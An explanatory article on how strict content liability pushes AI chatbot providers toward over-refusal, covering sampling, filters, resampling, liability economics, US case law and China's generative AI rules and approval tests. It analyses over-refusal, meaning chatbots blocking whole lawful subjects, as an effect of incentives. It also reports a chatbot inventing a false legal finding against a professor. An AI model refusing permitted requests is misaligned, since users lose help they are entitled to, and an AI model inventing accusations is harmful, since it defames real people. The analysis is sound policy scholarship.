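# Zero-tolerance content law and overcautious AI models

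## Content liability and how a language model produces an answer

Zero-tolerance content law is a loose name for rules that can penalize a supplier for a single piece of banned material, however careful the supplier was. What is banned varies by country and can include false accusations against a named person, copied song lyrics, sexual images of children, and political statements that a government forbids. Booksellers, newspapers and internet platforms have argued over such rules for decades. Companies that offer AI chatbots now face them too, and because chatbots generate text partly at random, these companies cannot promise that no answer will ever break the law. They can make unlawful answers rarer, but the easiest ways of doing so also block a good deal of lawful help. Engineers use the term over-refusal for cases where a model declines a request that it could have answered lawfully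 and safely.

### From prompt to answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the cycle. The model takes in all the text so far (the user's prompt, any hidden instructions and whatever it has already written). It computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations only twenty tokens long, so nobody can read all of a model's possible answers in advance and remove the unlawful ones.

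Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the random pick is. If s(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take an invented case. A model has written "In 2019 the mayor was", and only three continuations are in play: "elected" with a score of 2, "criticised" with 1 and "convicted" with 0. At a temperature of 1 the chance of "convicted" is 9%. At 0.5 it drops to 1.6%, and at 0.2 to about one in 22,000. At a temperature of 2 it rises to 19%.

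If this mayor has a clean record, roughly one run in eleven at temperature 1 begins a defamatory sentence, so the same prompt can produce a lawful answer today and an unlawful one tomorrow. The error also grows, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. After "convicted", the likely continuations are a charge, a court and a sentence. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) give a real example in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* One version of ChatGPT produced the false statement that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written articles on the subject. They note that such inventions often come with made-up quotations from reputable newspapers.

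Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily lawful. If "convicted" had scored highest, a temperature of zero would have produced the false accusation every time. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. The software always takes the token with the highest score, but the scores can shift slightly depending on how a server groups users' requests for processing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through a small model at temperature zero under five groupings. The answer diverged from the original at the 58th token in a batch of eight, and stayed the same in the other groupings. This shows that grouping can change an answer, but not how often it does. Answers can also change because providers sometimes replace the model behind a product name without telling anyone, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions.

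Refusals also vary by chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each across four temperatures. A second model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the twenty runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. Among runs at the same temperature, the label varied for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to how clearly training marks the boundary in each case.

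The overall figure of 24.9% should be discounted somewhat because many of the changes were between refusal and partial answer. It fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The labelling model also sometimes contradicted itself, and all four models were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may be more consistent. The result is still relevant to what a provider can prove by testing. For one of the models, a single trial matched the majority verdict of all twenty only 92.5% of the time. Where a model complied at least once, a user could typically expect to get the harmful answer within two tries.

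The useful quantity for the law is the violation probability, the chance that one answer contains content the law bans. A provider can lower this probability, but Henderson and colleagues observe that language models rarely come with a theoretical guarantee of safe output, and they find no easy or perfect technical fix.

### Where a provider can intervene

Two of the available measures shape the model before anyone uses it. The provider can leave material out of the training data, so that the model has less banned content to imitate. This does not fully solve the problem, because a model can produce harmful text that was not in its training data. The provider can also train the model to refuse, usually by having people rate sample answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer.

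Other measures act while the service is running. A check on the prompt can stop a request before it reaches the model. The provider can lower the temperature or rule out particular tokens during sampling. A check on the finished answer can block it before it reaches the user. Either check may be a deterministic filter, such as a keyword list that always blocks the same text, or a classifier, a trained model that scores the text and blocks it above a chosen threshold. When a check blocks something, the provider usually sends a fixed sentence written in advance, which is the only kind of output whose lawfulness a lawyer can settle beforehand. The last resort is to withdraw the feature everywhere or to geoblock it, which means withdrawing it only for users in certain countries.

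*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model. Of 720 prompts labelled harmful, the model answered 527 without the classifier and 17 with it. The classifier also blocked 24 prompts from a set of harmless ones that sound alarming. The number of these false positives depends on where the provider sets the threshold. The study also tested a two-stage arrangement that blocked high-scoring prompts immediately, let middling ones through to the model, and then checked the answer.

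*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, reports that the most common arrangement is to block the prompt and return a fixed refusal. In that study, blocking made answers safer but noticeably less useful. Two gentler designs did better overall. One adds a warning to the model's instructions when a prompt looks harmful, and the other rewrites the harmful parts of an answer. But in both designs a model still writes the final text, so some chance of a violation remains. A provider that fears even a single violation therefore has a reason to prefer blocking.

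Where a restriction is stored also affects where it applies. Training changes the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines its scores, so a refusal trained into the weights is present in every copy of the model, including downloaded ones, in every country. A filter is part of the service instead. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small models, keeps the moderation rules in a configuration that the operator controls. The operator can revise the rules or swap the underlying model without retraining. A company can run such a filter in one country and leave it off in another, but the filter doesn't apply when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model on their own computer.

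### Strict liability, fault liability and kinds of penalty

Strict liability makes someone responsible for a banned result no matter how much care they took to prevent it. Fault liability applies only if they took less care than the law requires, and the required care varies. Some rules punish only people who knew what they were distributing, some punish people who ignored a complaint, and others punish people who were merely negligent.

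*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech group FIRE, describes a case that shows the difference between strict liability and negligence. Two people picked and ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher under both theories. Under strict product liability, they would have had to show only that the book was defective and had injured them. Under negligence, they also had to show that the publisher had a duty to its readers to check the facts and had failed to do so. An American appeals court rejected both claims because product liability covers physical objects, not ideas, and publishers have no duty to check the facts.

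Penalties differ as much as standards of care do. Damages go to the injured person. A fine per breach goes to the state and grows with the number of banned outputs, which is a serious risk for a service that produces millions of answers a day. A criminal offence can put an individual in prison. Losing a licence ends the whole business, including its lawful answers. Civil liability can be a greater threat than criminal liability. In the libel case *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, discussed below, the civil award was a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel statute, and the newspaper had none of the protections of a criminal trial, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

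Few regimes are literally zero-tolerance. Most refer to knowledge, notice or reasonable effort, and enforcers may overlook isolated slips even when a rule looks absolute. Here, a rule counts as zero-tolerance if a single output can trigger a sanction even though the provider took reasonable care. A law that fines a company for each forbidden image, whether or not it uses a filter, meets this test, but a law that fines it for operating without a filter does not, because the company can comply fully by installing one.

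### Collateral censorship

The classic argument that strict liability suppresses lawful speech comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959). A bookseller received a jail sentence under a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, even if the seller didn't know what was in it. California compared the ordinance to food law, which holds a distributor responsible for impure food no matter how careful he was. The Court accepted that the Constitution did not protect obscene books, but it still reversed the conviction. It reasoned that a bookseller liable for every page in the shop would sell only what he had inspected. Because he could inspect only a little, the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones, which the Court called censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered".

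The Court reasoned from incentives and cited no count of books that had disappeared from the shelves. It acknowledged in a footnote that scholars had questioned whether absolute liability makes people more careful. It also kept its holding narrow, conceding that any obscenity law will cause some self-censorship and leaving open whether a state might require a bookseller to investigate. Justice Black agreed with the outcome but thought that requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge would make little difference, because the threat of prison burdens the press either way. If Black was right, moving from strict to fault liability will not by itself cure overcaution.

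Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same argument to civil damages in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*. An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. Alabama law excused true statements, but the Court thought this insufficient, because people who doubt that they can prove the truth in court, or who fear the cost of trying, will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and keep quiet about things that are true. To protect true statements, the Court chose to let some false ones go unpunished. It required public officials to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

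The law professor Michael Meyerson coined the term "collateral censorship" in 1995 for the version of this problem that involves an intermediary. Jack Balkin's essay *Free Speech Is a Triangle* defines it as the state targeting A to control the speech of B. His earlier *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014) describes it as part of a wider change. Governments once threatened speakers and publishers directly, and now they also pressure search engines, payment systems and other services that speakers depend on. The owners of those services often cooperate without being threatened.

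Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains why an intermediary would suppress more speech than the speaker would. A person who posts an accusation against an employer may gain a reputation, revenge or the sense of having warned others. The website gets none of these benefits, and its advertising income hardly changes if it removes one post. It also knows less about the facts and has less time to investigate them. The same penalty therefore deters the website more than the speaker, and the website may remove true whistleblowing first because it is the riskiest content to host. Wu argues that making websites liable only after a complaint does not solve the problem, because the easy response is to delete whatever anyone complains about.

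### When the provider's own system writes the text

A chatbot's provider runs the system that composes the text, while booksellers and online platforms distribute what other people wrote. In the United States, a statute known as Section 230 shields websites from most liability for information that someone else provides. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that this shield should not apply to a chatbot's answers, because they are information from the company's own program.

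Strictly speaking, then, there is no separate speaker, the B in Balkin's scheme, and a provider that refuses too much is censoring itself. But its incentives are closer to an intermediary's. Balkin explains that the law can hold a newspaper responsible for its reporters because a newspaper has an interest in defending what it prints. A chatbot company has little attachment to any one answer about a mayor. It loses little by refusing that question, although it will lose customers if it refuses too many. Wu would deny immunity to anyone in the position of an original speaker, but decides who that is by looking at incentives, and criticises courts for asking only who created the content. The provider is hard to classify by that test because it is exposed to liability as an author but, like an intermediary, has little interest in defending any individual sentence.

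Unlike a bookseller, who cannot rewrite the stock, a provider can lower the violation probability of every later answer by retraining the model or changing the filter. This is the best reason for holding providers to some standard of care. Henderson and colleagues oppose a general immunity for providers, but they also warn against sweeping liability and want rules that reward investment in specific safeguards. A provider cannot, however, read each answer before it goes out, as an editor could. Tone expects companies under broad liability to block whole subjects instead. FIRE campaigns against such liability and has an interest in this prediction, but the prediction follows from the same reasoning that the Court applied to the bookshop.

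## Why a small chance of a banned answer leads to wide refusal

In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a bookseller liable for every page would stock fewer books, but it had no way to estimate how many fewer. The effect on a chatbot's refusals can be roughly calculated, because the chance of a banned answer and its cost can both be expressed as numbers. Outsiders can measure how often a model over-refuses, but only the companies know what an answer earns them or what they fear a violation would cost. Invented values are enough to show how refusals change with the penalty.

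### The odds of a clean year

If each answer has violation probability v and a service gives N independent answers, the chance that none of them breaks the law is

(1 − v)^N ≈ e^(−Nv)

Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a year. If one answer in a million is unlawful, the provider should expect about 100 violations a year and has practically no chance of avoiding them all. At one in 100 million, it should expect one violation, and the chance of a year without any is still only 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, the expected number of violations must fall to about 0.05 a year, or about 5 unlawful answers in 10 billion.

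In practice, answers are not independent, because many users ask the same question and a flaw in the model can give all of them the same false sentence. For a given average number of violations, this clustering makes years with none more common and bad years worse. That helps a provider that would lose its licence at the first violation, but not one that pays a fine for each, because its expected fines depend only on the average.

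Proving such a low rate by testing is nearly impossible. By the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that v is below 5 in 10 billion, the provider would need about 6 billion test answers with none banned, sixty times as many answers as the service gives in a year. It would also need to check them all without error and use test prompts that resemble what users will ask.

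*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way around this. Each query has some chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, and the paper finds that the largest of these chances grows predictably as the number of queries rises. Its forecasts reach up to a thousand times more queries than were tested, so the invented provider could learn something about its risk over a year from 100,000 test prompts. That would help it find and fix weak spots before launch, but it would not help much in court under strict liability, where evidence of careful testing is no defence.

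### When refusing pays

Suppose that answering a prompt earns the provider B, that a violation costs it L on average, and that the chance of a violation on this prompt is q. Answering is then worth B − qL. If refusing is worth nothing, the provider refuses whenever

q > B/L

Suppose the provider's gain from answering a prompt, B, is one cent. If a violation costs 100 euros, the provider refuses when the risk is above 1 in 10,000. If a violation costs 250,000 euros, the threshold falls to 4 in 100 million. For prompts at that lower threshold, the provider refuses about 25 million lawful requests for each violation it prevents.

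Refusals annoy customers. If each one costs the provider five cents of goodwill, the threshold for refusing rises sixfold, but with a penalty of 250,000 euros the provider would still refuse whenever the chance of a banned answer exceeded about 1 in 4 million. Competition for users therefore discourages overcaution, but only weakly when the penalty is large.

Refusals are wide because the provider cannot measure q, the chance of a banned answer, for each prompt. It can only estimate the average for a class of similar prompts, such as questions about named people and crime. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 in this class has a 1% chance of producing a defamatory answer and the others carry no risk. The average risk is then 1 in 100,000. The provider answers the whole class if the penalty is 100 euros, but if the penalty is 250,000 euros, it refuses the whole class, including the 999 prompts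 in 1,000 that carry no risk.

A better way to tell the prompts apart would help only if it were cheap. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) models a platform that knows only the probability that a user's post is harmful. The platform can leave the post up, take it down, or pay to find out for certain. For a chatbot, paying to find out is better than refusing only if the investigation costs less than the answer earns. An ordinary answer earns too little to cover a lawyer's review, so the realistic choice is between automated checks and refusal.

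The rule also helps separate caution caused by law from caution that would exist anyway. A false accusation brings bad press as well as a lawsuit. If the bad press costs the provider 50,000 euros, it already refuses when the chance of a false accusation reaches 2 in 10 million, even without the law, and a legal penalty of 100 euros changes almost nothing. A penalty of 250,000 euros lowers the threshold to about 3 in 100 million, making the provider six times stricter. Leaving reputation out of the calculation would wrongly attribute all of the provider's caution to the law.

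### Choosing a filter

The same pressure affects the choice of filter. Suppose that 100 prompts in every million would lead to a banned answer. A narrow filter catches 99% of these and blocks 0.5% of lawful prompts by mistake. A broad filter catches 99.99% and blocks 10% of lawful prompts. If each blocked lawful prompt loses the provider one cent and each missed bad prompt produces one penalised answer, the invented figures per million prompts are:

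| | Bad prompts missed | Lawful prompts blocked | Provider's cost if L is €100 | Provider's cost if L is €250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | €10,000 | €25,000,000 |
| Narrow filter | 1 | about 5,000 | €150 | €250,050 |
| Broad filter | 0.01 | about 100,000 | €1,001 | €3,500 |

The broad filter is cheaper once a violation costs more than about 960 euros. Compared with the narrow filter, it prevents roughly one more violation and blocks 95,000 more lawful prompts. Bad prompts are so rare that even the narrow filter blocks about fifty lawful prompts for each bad one it stops, and the broad filter blocks about a thousand.

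Even with the broad filter, the provider has the same 37% chance of a year without a violation, because the filter misses an average of one of the 10,000 bad prompts among 100 million. To raise that chance to 95%, the filter would have to catch about 99.9995% of bad prompts. A provider that must avoid every violation is therefore likely to withdraw the feature or refuse the whole subject.

### What temperature and resampling can do

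As the example of the mayor showed, lowering the temperature to zero removes unlikely errors, but it also makes the model make an error every time if that error is its most likely answer. If the model gives "convicted" a 60% chance for another innocent mayor, that chance rises to 100%. The number of violations across all prompts can therefore go up or down.

Testers are more likely to find a repeatable error, and the provider can then block that sentence with a deterministic filter. But users can phrase a question in endless ways, and a clean result for one wording proves little about the next. Until the provider finds the error, a law that counts each output separately may count the same sentence thousands of times.

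*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives some direct evidence that errors survive at temperature zero. It reports an experiment in which a model answered 100 mathematics questions at this setting and the researchers read the answers by hand. The paper estimates that 8% of the answers with the correct final result had faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest questions. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the percentages are out of date, but a checker that looked only at the final result would have passed every one of these flawed answers.

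Resampling depends on exactly this kind of checker. The software drafts an answer and runs a filter over it. If the filter rejects the draft, the software samples another, and it continues until one passes. The attraction is that a false positive costs only some extra computing, and the user still gets an answer. If the filter misses a share m of unlawful drafts and rejects a share f of lawful ones, the chance that a draft which passes is unlawful is

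vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f))

With v at 1 in 1,000, m at 1% and f at 5%, this comes to about 1 in 95,000, a large improvement for very little lost help. More retries cannot improve it, because drafts the filter misses never trigger a retry.

On dangerous prompts, resampling can be riskier than blocking. Suppose that 90% of the model's drafts for some prompt are unlawful. If the provider refuses as soon as the filter rejects a draft, the user has a 0.9% chance of receiving an unlawful answer. If the provider resamples until a draft passes, the chance rises to almost 9%, because the filter could miss an unlawful draft on each new try. A provider that fears a single violation therefore has a reason to refuse after the first rejection, even though a second draft might have been lawful.

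How much resampling helps depends on the quality of the checker, and published error rates are not encouraging. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automated checkers used in training, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In the formula above, those rates would cut a small violation probability by only 60%. Another checker in the survey accepted just 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers in a test, but it rejected 39.2% of correct answers. It would cut violations about thirtyfold. Like the broad filter, it would reject many acceptable drafts, but with resampling most of those rejections would turn into delays.

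These checkers judged mathematics. A checker for one narrow legal category might do better, but the provider would still need an independent way to find out. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a persistent gap between resampling with perfect checkers and with imperfect ones. Its experiments used programming problems, and the researchers note that they would have missed the gap if they had used the same tests to select and grade programs. A provider that audits its chatbot with the same filter that screens its answers will find no violations, however many there are. Some sampling methods come with a mathematical guarantee against copying protected text, which is a narrower problem.

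### The economic case for strict liability

In reply to the worry about overcaution, economists argue that if a company pays for exactly the harm it causes, it has a reason to take the right amount of care.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model of liability. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and any harm, so it minimises the same sum. Under a fault rule, a court that knows the best level of care can require it. A company that meets this standard pays only for its care, while one that falls short must also pay for any harm. Complying is therefore cheaper, and both rules lead to the same level of care.

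*Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) applies this to a developer who can spend $100 on an extra hour of code review, which lowers the chance of a $20,000 harm from 10% to 9%. The developer's expected cost, including the review, falls from $2,000 to $1,900 under strict liability and from $2,000 to $100 under a fault rule, so the developer does the review in either case.

Strict liability and fault rules differ in how much risky activity they encourage. Shavell (1980) compared them in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assuming that nobody minds risk as such and that courts cost nothing to run. A careful company under a fault rule does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. In Sarel's example, a developer can launch one or two algorithms. After the costs of care and harm, launching one makes a net gain of $400 and launching both makes a net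 loss of $700. The developer launches one under strict liability but both under a fault rule, because the victims then bear the harm.

A chatbot gives fewer answers by refusing more prompts, so on this view some refusals are desirable. If an answer is worth ten cents in total, one to the provider and nine to the user, and a violation does 100 euros of harm, the answer is worth giving as long as the risk of a violation is below 1 in 1,000. Answering riskier prompts would do more harm than good, even if most of the answers were lawful.

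### Which assumptions fail

This invented provider keeps only one cent of the ten, so it refuses at a 1 in 10,000 chance of a banned answer, rather than 1 in 1,000, even when the penalty exactly equals the harm. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, identified this problem for internet companies. In his example, each photograph on a website is worth 200 to the site's owner, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringement costs 1,000. One screening technology finds half of the infringing photographs. A second finds 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. Both cost 20 per photograph. An owner who runs her own server makes 120 per photograph with the first and 110 with the second, so she chooses the first. A hosting company on a flat fee loses nothing when a lawful photograph is removed, so it compares only screening and liability costs. These total 70 per photograph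 with the first technology and 60 with the second, so it chooses the second.

Hamdani also cites a real case in which the band Metallica sued Yale University in 2000 because students were using its network to share music through Napster. Yale, which bore the legal risk while its students got most of the benefit, immediately blocked Napster.

Hamdani accepts strict liability for people who commit the wrong themselves and objects to it only for third parties such as hosts. A chatbot provider is as hard to classify under this distinction as under Wu's test. How closely it resembles a host depends on how it charges. In Shavell's model, companies add the expected harm to the price, and customers who value the product pay the higher price. A provider that charged for each answer could do something similar. With a flat monthly subscription, one more answer earns the provider almost nothing, so it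 loses money from refusals only if they drive customers away.

The penalty may also exceed the harm. Shavell finds that under strict liability, an excessive penalty leads to too much care and too little activity. If a violation does 100 euros of harm but costs the provider 250,000, the provider refuses once the chance of a violation reaches 4 in 100 million, when the right threshold is 1 in 1,000. The provider's threshold is therefore 25,000 times too strict. A factor of 2,500 comes from the excessive penalty, and a factor of ten comes from the benefit the provider doesn't capture.

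There is, however, a good argument for large penalties when wrongdoers often escape. Shavell recommends setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If an unlawful answer does 100 euros of harm and the authorities catch only one in 2,500, the right fine is 250,000 euros, because the average fine per violation then equals the 100 euros of harm. Chatbot conversations are private and many violations will go unnoticed, so a large fine does not by itself prove overdeterrence. Overdeterrence arises when the fine is large and detection is also likely, for instance because regulators or campaigners test the chatbot themselves.

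Shavell's 1980 assumption that companies don't mind risk is also doubtful here. Hamdani defends it for internet companies, arguing that they can buy insurance or have many shareholders. But some American jurisdictions forbid insurance against punitive damages, and insurance can't keep a manager out of prison or restore a lost licence. A manager who faces either penalty may refuse far more requests than the expected penalty would justify.

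Strict liability also relies on the provider's own estimate of the risk. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, shows that a fault rule is better when the injurer believes harm is more likely than the victim does, and strict liability with extra damages is better in the opposite case. A cautious provider that uses the rule of three will almost always estimate the risk too high. After a million clean test answers on a subject, it can claim only that the risk is below 3 in a million. To show that the risk is below the threshold of 4 in 100 million, it would need 75 million clean answers. Until then, it may refuse a subject that is in fact safe enough.

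Strict liability can make a rich provider too cautious but still leave a poor one too careless, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell shows that this limit weakens the company's incentive to take care. A start-up with 50,000 euros treats a penalty of 250,000 euros as one of 50,000, or ignores it if the business is failing anyway.

### What a fault rule changes

If courts treat the narrow filter as sufficient care, a provider that installs it owes nothing for the one bad prompt in a million that gets through, so it has no legal reason to install the broad filter and block 95,000 more lawful prompts. Anyone defamed by the answer to that bad prompt bears the loss. A fault rule is also harder for courts to apply, because they have to know what filters can do and what the blocked answers were worth, whereas strict liability only requires them to measure the harm. If they set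 the standard at the broad filter, most providers will comply and overblock again.

Uncertainty about the standard has a similar effect. Shavell explains that when courts sometimes misjudge care, companies take more than the law requires, because liability jumps from nothing to the full amount at the line and a margin of safety costs them little. With the invented filters and a penalty of 250,000 euros, a 0.4% chance that a court will wrongly condemn the narrow filter is enough to make the broad one the better choice. With a penalty of 100 euros, the provider would keep the narrow filter even if a court were certain to condemn it. For this provider, the size of the penalty matters more than whether the law is called strict. This somewhat supports Justice Black's doubt that requiring proof of knowledge would make much difference.

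Hamdani suggests keeping strict liability but reducing the penalty. In the example with ten cents of total value, a penalty of 10 euros for 100 euros of harm would give the provider the right threshold of 1 in 1,000. But he warns that this works only if the company loses something each time it blocks an item, as an auction site loses its commission. A company that charges a flat subscription may lose nothing, and then even a small penalty makes refusal the safer choice. Alternatively, he suggests that a court or regulator set the level of monitoring directly. If a regulator publishes a figure in advance, as China's standard for generative AI does with its numerical tolerances, companies also don't have to guess what is required.

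## China: the generative AI standard and the courts

China publishes numerical tolerances for chatbots, but they apply only to the tests used in a company's application for approval. Once the service opens, everything it produces is subject to other duties, which contain no percentages. These duties come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government departments issued in July 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt universities and companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

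### Duties, registration and sanctions

Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information", and forbids infringing other people's reputation or privacy. None of these clauses has an exception for a provider that took care. On discrimination and accuracy, providers must only take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and to make answers more accurate and reliable; the text doesn't require them to succeed.

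Some of the banned categories are vague, so a provider can't easily tell whether, for example, a truthful answer about a collapsed bridge harms the nation's image. Even a provider that could read the model's answer in advance might not know whether an official would object. A cautious company will therefore estimate the risk to be even higher.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so a chatbot company in China cannot argue that it merely passes on what others wrote. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities. If the provider discovers someone using the service for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records, and report the activity as well.

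A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. In practice, it needs approval before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, reports a total of 1,245 filed services by the end of October 2026. Another 955 applications, built on models that others had already filed, had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

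The Measures set no fines of their own. Authorities penalise violations under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws specify no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Police penalties and criminal prosecution are also possible. The regulator can arrange technical measures, such as blocking, against services based abroad.

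As written, the rule is zero-tolerance, because one subversive answer breaches Article 4 however good the filters were. A single breach may bring only an order to correct it, but a small chance of suspension can matter more than the likely warning. If one violation in 10,000 leads to a suspension that costs the company 10 million euros, the average cost per violation is 1,000 euros. That is just above the 960 euros at which the hypothetical provider switched from the narrow filter to the broad one.

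### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, the regulator still cited the 2023 Measures as the basis for registration, but other rules now apply alongside them. Labelling requirements for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Separate interim measures for services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The bulletin also lists a government statement that work on a general AI law is speeding up.

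Much of the visible enforcement happens through national campaigns. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that the authorities dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content between April and June 2025. In April 2026, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the next, larger campaign would last four months and would also check whether models had registered and how companies reviewed their safety.

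The first phase targeted unregistered models and platforms with weak filtering, among other problems. The regulator's statement, which Xinhua published as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), says more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents had been dealt with by early July. It also says that Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and that the developer Zhipu built a model to recheck difficult conversations, such as those in which the user's intention reverses partway through. Officials in Zhejiang province organised frequent regression tests, which rerun old questions to see whether a change to a model has brought back old faults.

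By September, the authorities had removed another 5.6 million items and dealt with 2,400 more websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of training material and answers for Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the country's main chatbots.

These reports are fairly good evidence that the law causes filtering, since the companies added filters during a campaign against weak ones. The figures are poor evidence of how much lawful help users lost, because they come from the regulator, mix chatbots with face-swapping accounts and other products, and don't count refusals. Neither report on the 2026 results mentions a penalty against a major chatbot for a single bad answer. By targeting weak filtering, the regulator seems to judge companies partly by their precautions, which is closer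 to fault liability than the wording of Article 4 suggests.

### The approval tests

The numerical tolerances are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its stated purpose is to support filing and registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. The many organisations that drafted it include companies that are assessed against it, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

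An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content and largely repeat Article 4, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, including reputation and privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

To prepare for testing, the company then compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. Each of the eight political risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine discrimination risks needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses which risks most of the keywords cover. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and at least 500 that it must answer. It updates these questions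 every month.

The testers draw samples from each bank:

| Questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test bank | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | 100 answers containing a risk |
| Must-refuse bank | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 questions answered |
| Must-answer bank | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 questions refused |

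The company must reach 90% on the general bank twice, once with people checking the answers and once with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. The standard also allows some banned content in training data, which passes a manual check of 4,000 items if no more than 160 contain it.

The test questions are built around the 31 risks, so a model that fails on 10% of them will fail on a far smaller share of ordinary requests for recipes or computer code. This makes a 10% failure rate less lenient than it sounds beside the invented target of 5 unlawful answers in 10 billion. A company can also measure a 10% failure rate, unlike a rate of 5 in 10 billion. If exactly 100 of 1,000 answers fail, the true failure rate for questions of that kind is probably between 8% and 12%.

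The samples of 300 are less precise. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of must-answer questions would still pass about one time in ten. To be 99% sure of passing each test, a company needs a model that wrongly refuses less than about 2.7% of must-answer questions and answers less than about 2.7% of must-refuse questions. Unlike the companies in Shavell's model, which could safely take extra care, a company that makes its AI model more cautious to pass the must-refuse test risks failing the must-answer test.

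### What the tests leave out

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before filtering. A company therefore can't pass by putting a strict filter around a model that readily produces banned content. It has to train much of the caution into the model itself. Filters remain necessary, because a model that barely passes still gives a bad answer to one test question in ten. If a filter catches 99% of those answers, users would still see a bad answer to one question in 1,000. The standard sets no pass mark for the filtered output.

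The standard does require providers to screen users' prompts with keywords, classifiers or other means, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material. Repeated false positives could therefore get a history student suspended, since the student's questions may contain the same keywords as an agitator's. For models that run on a phone or other device, the standard calls for a security module that checks answers against a keyword list and updates the list whenever the device is online. This gives providers some of the control they normally lose when a model runs outside their servers, at least for services offered through official channels.

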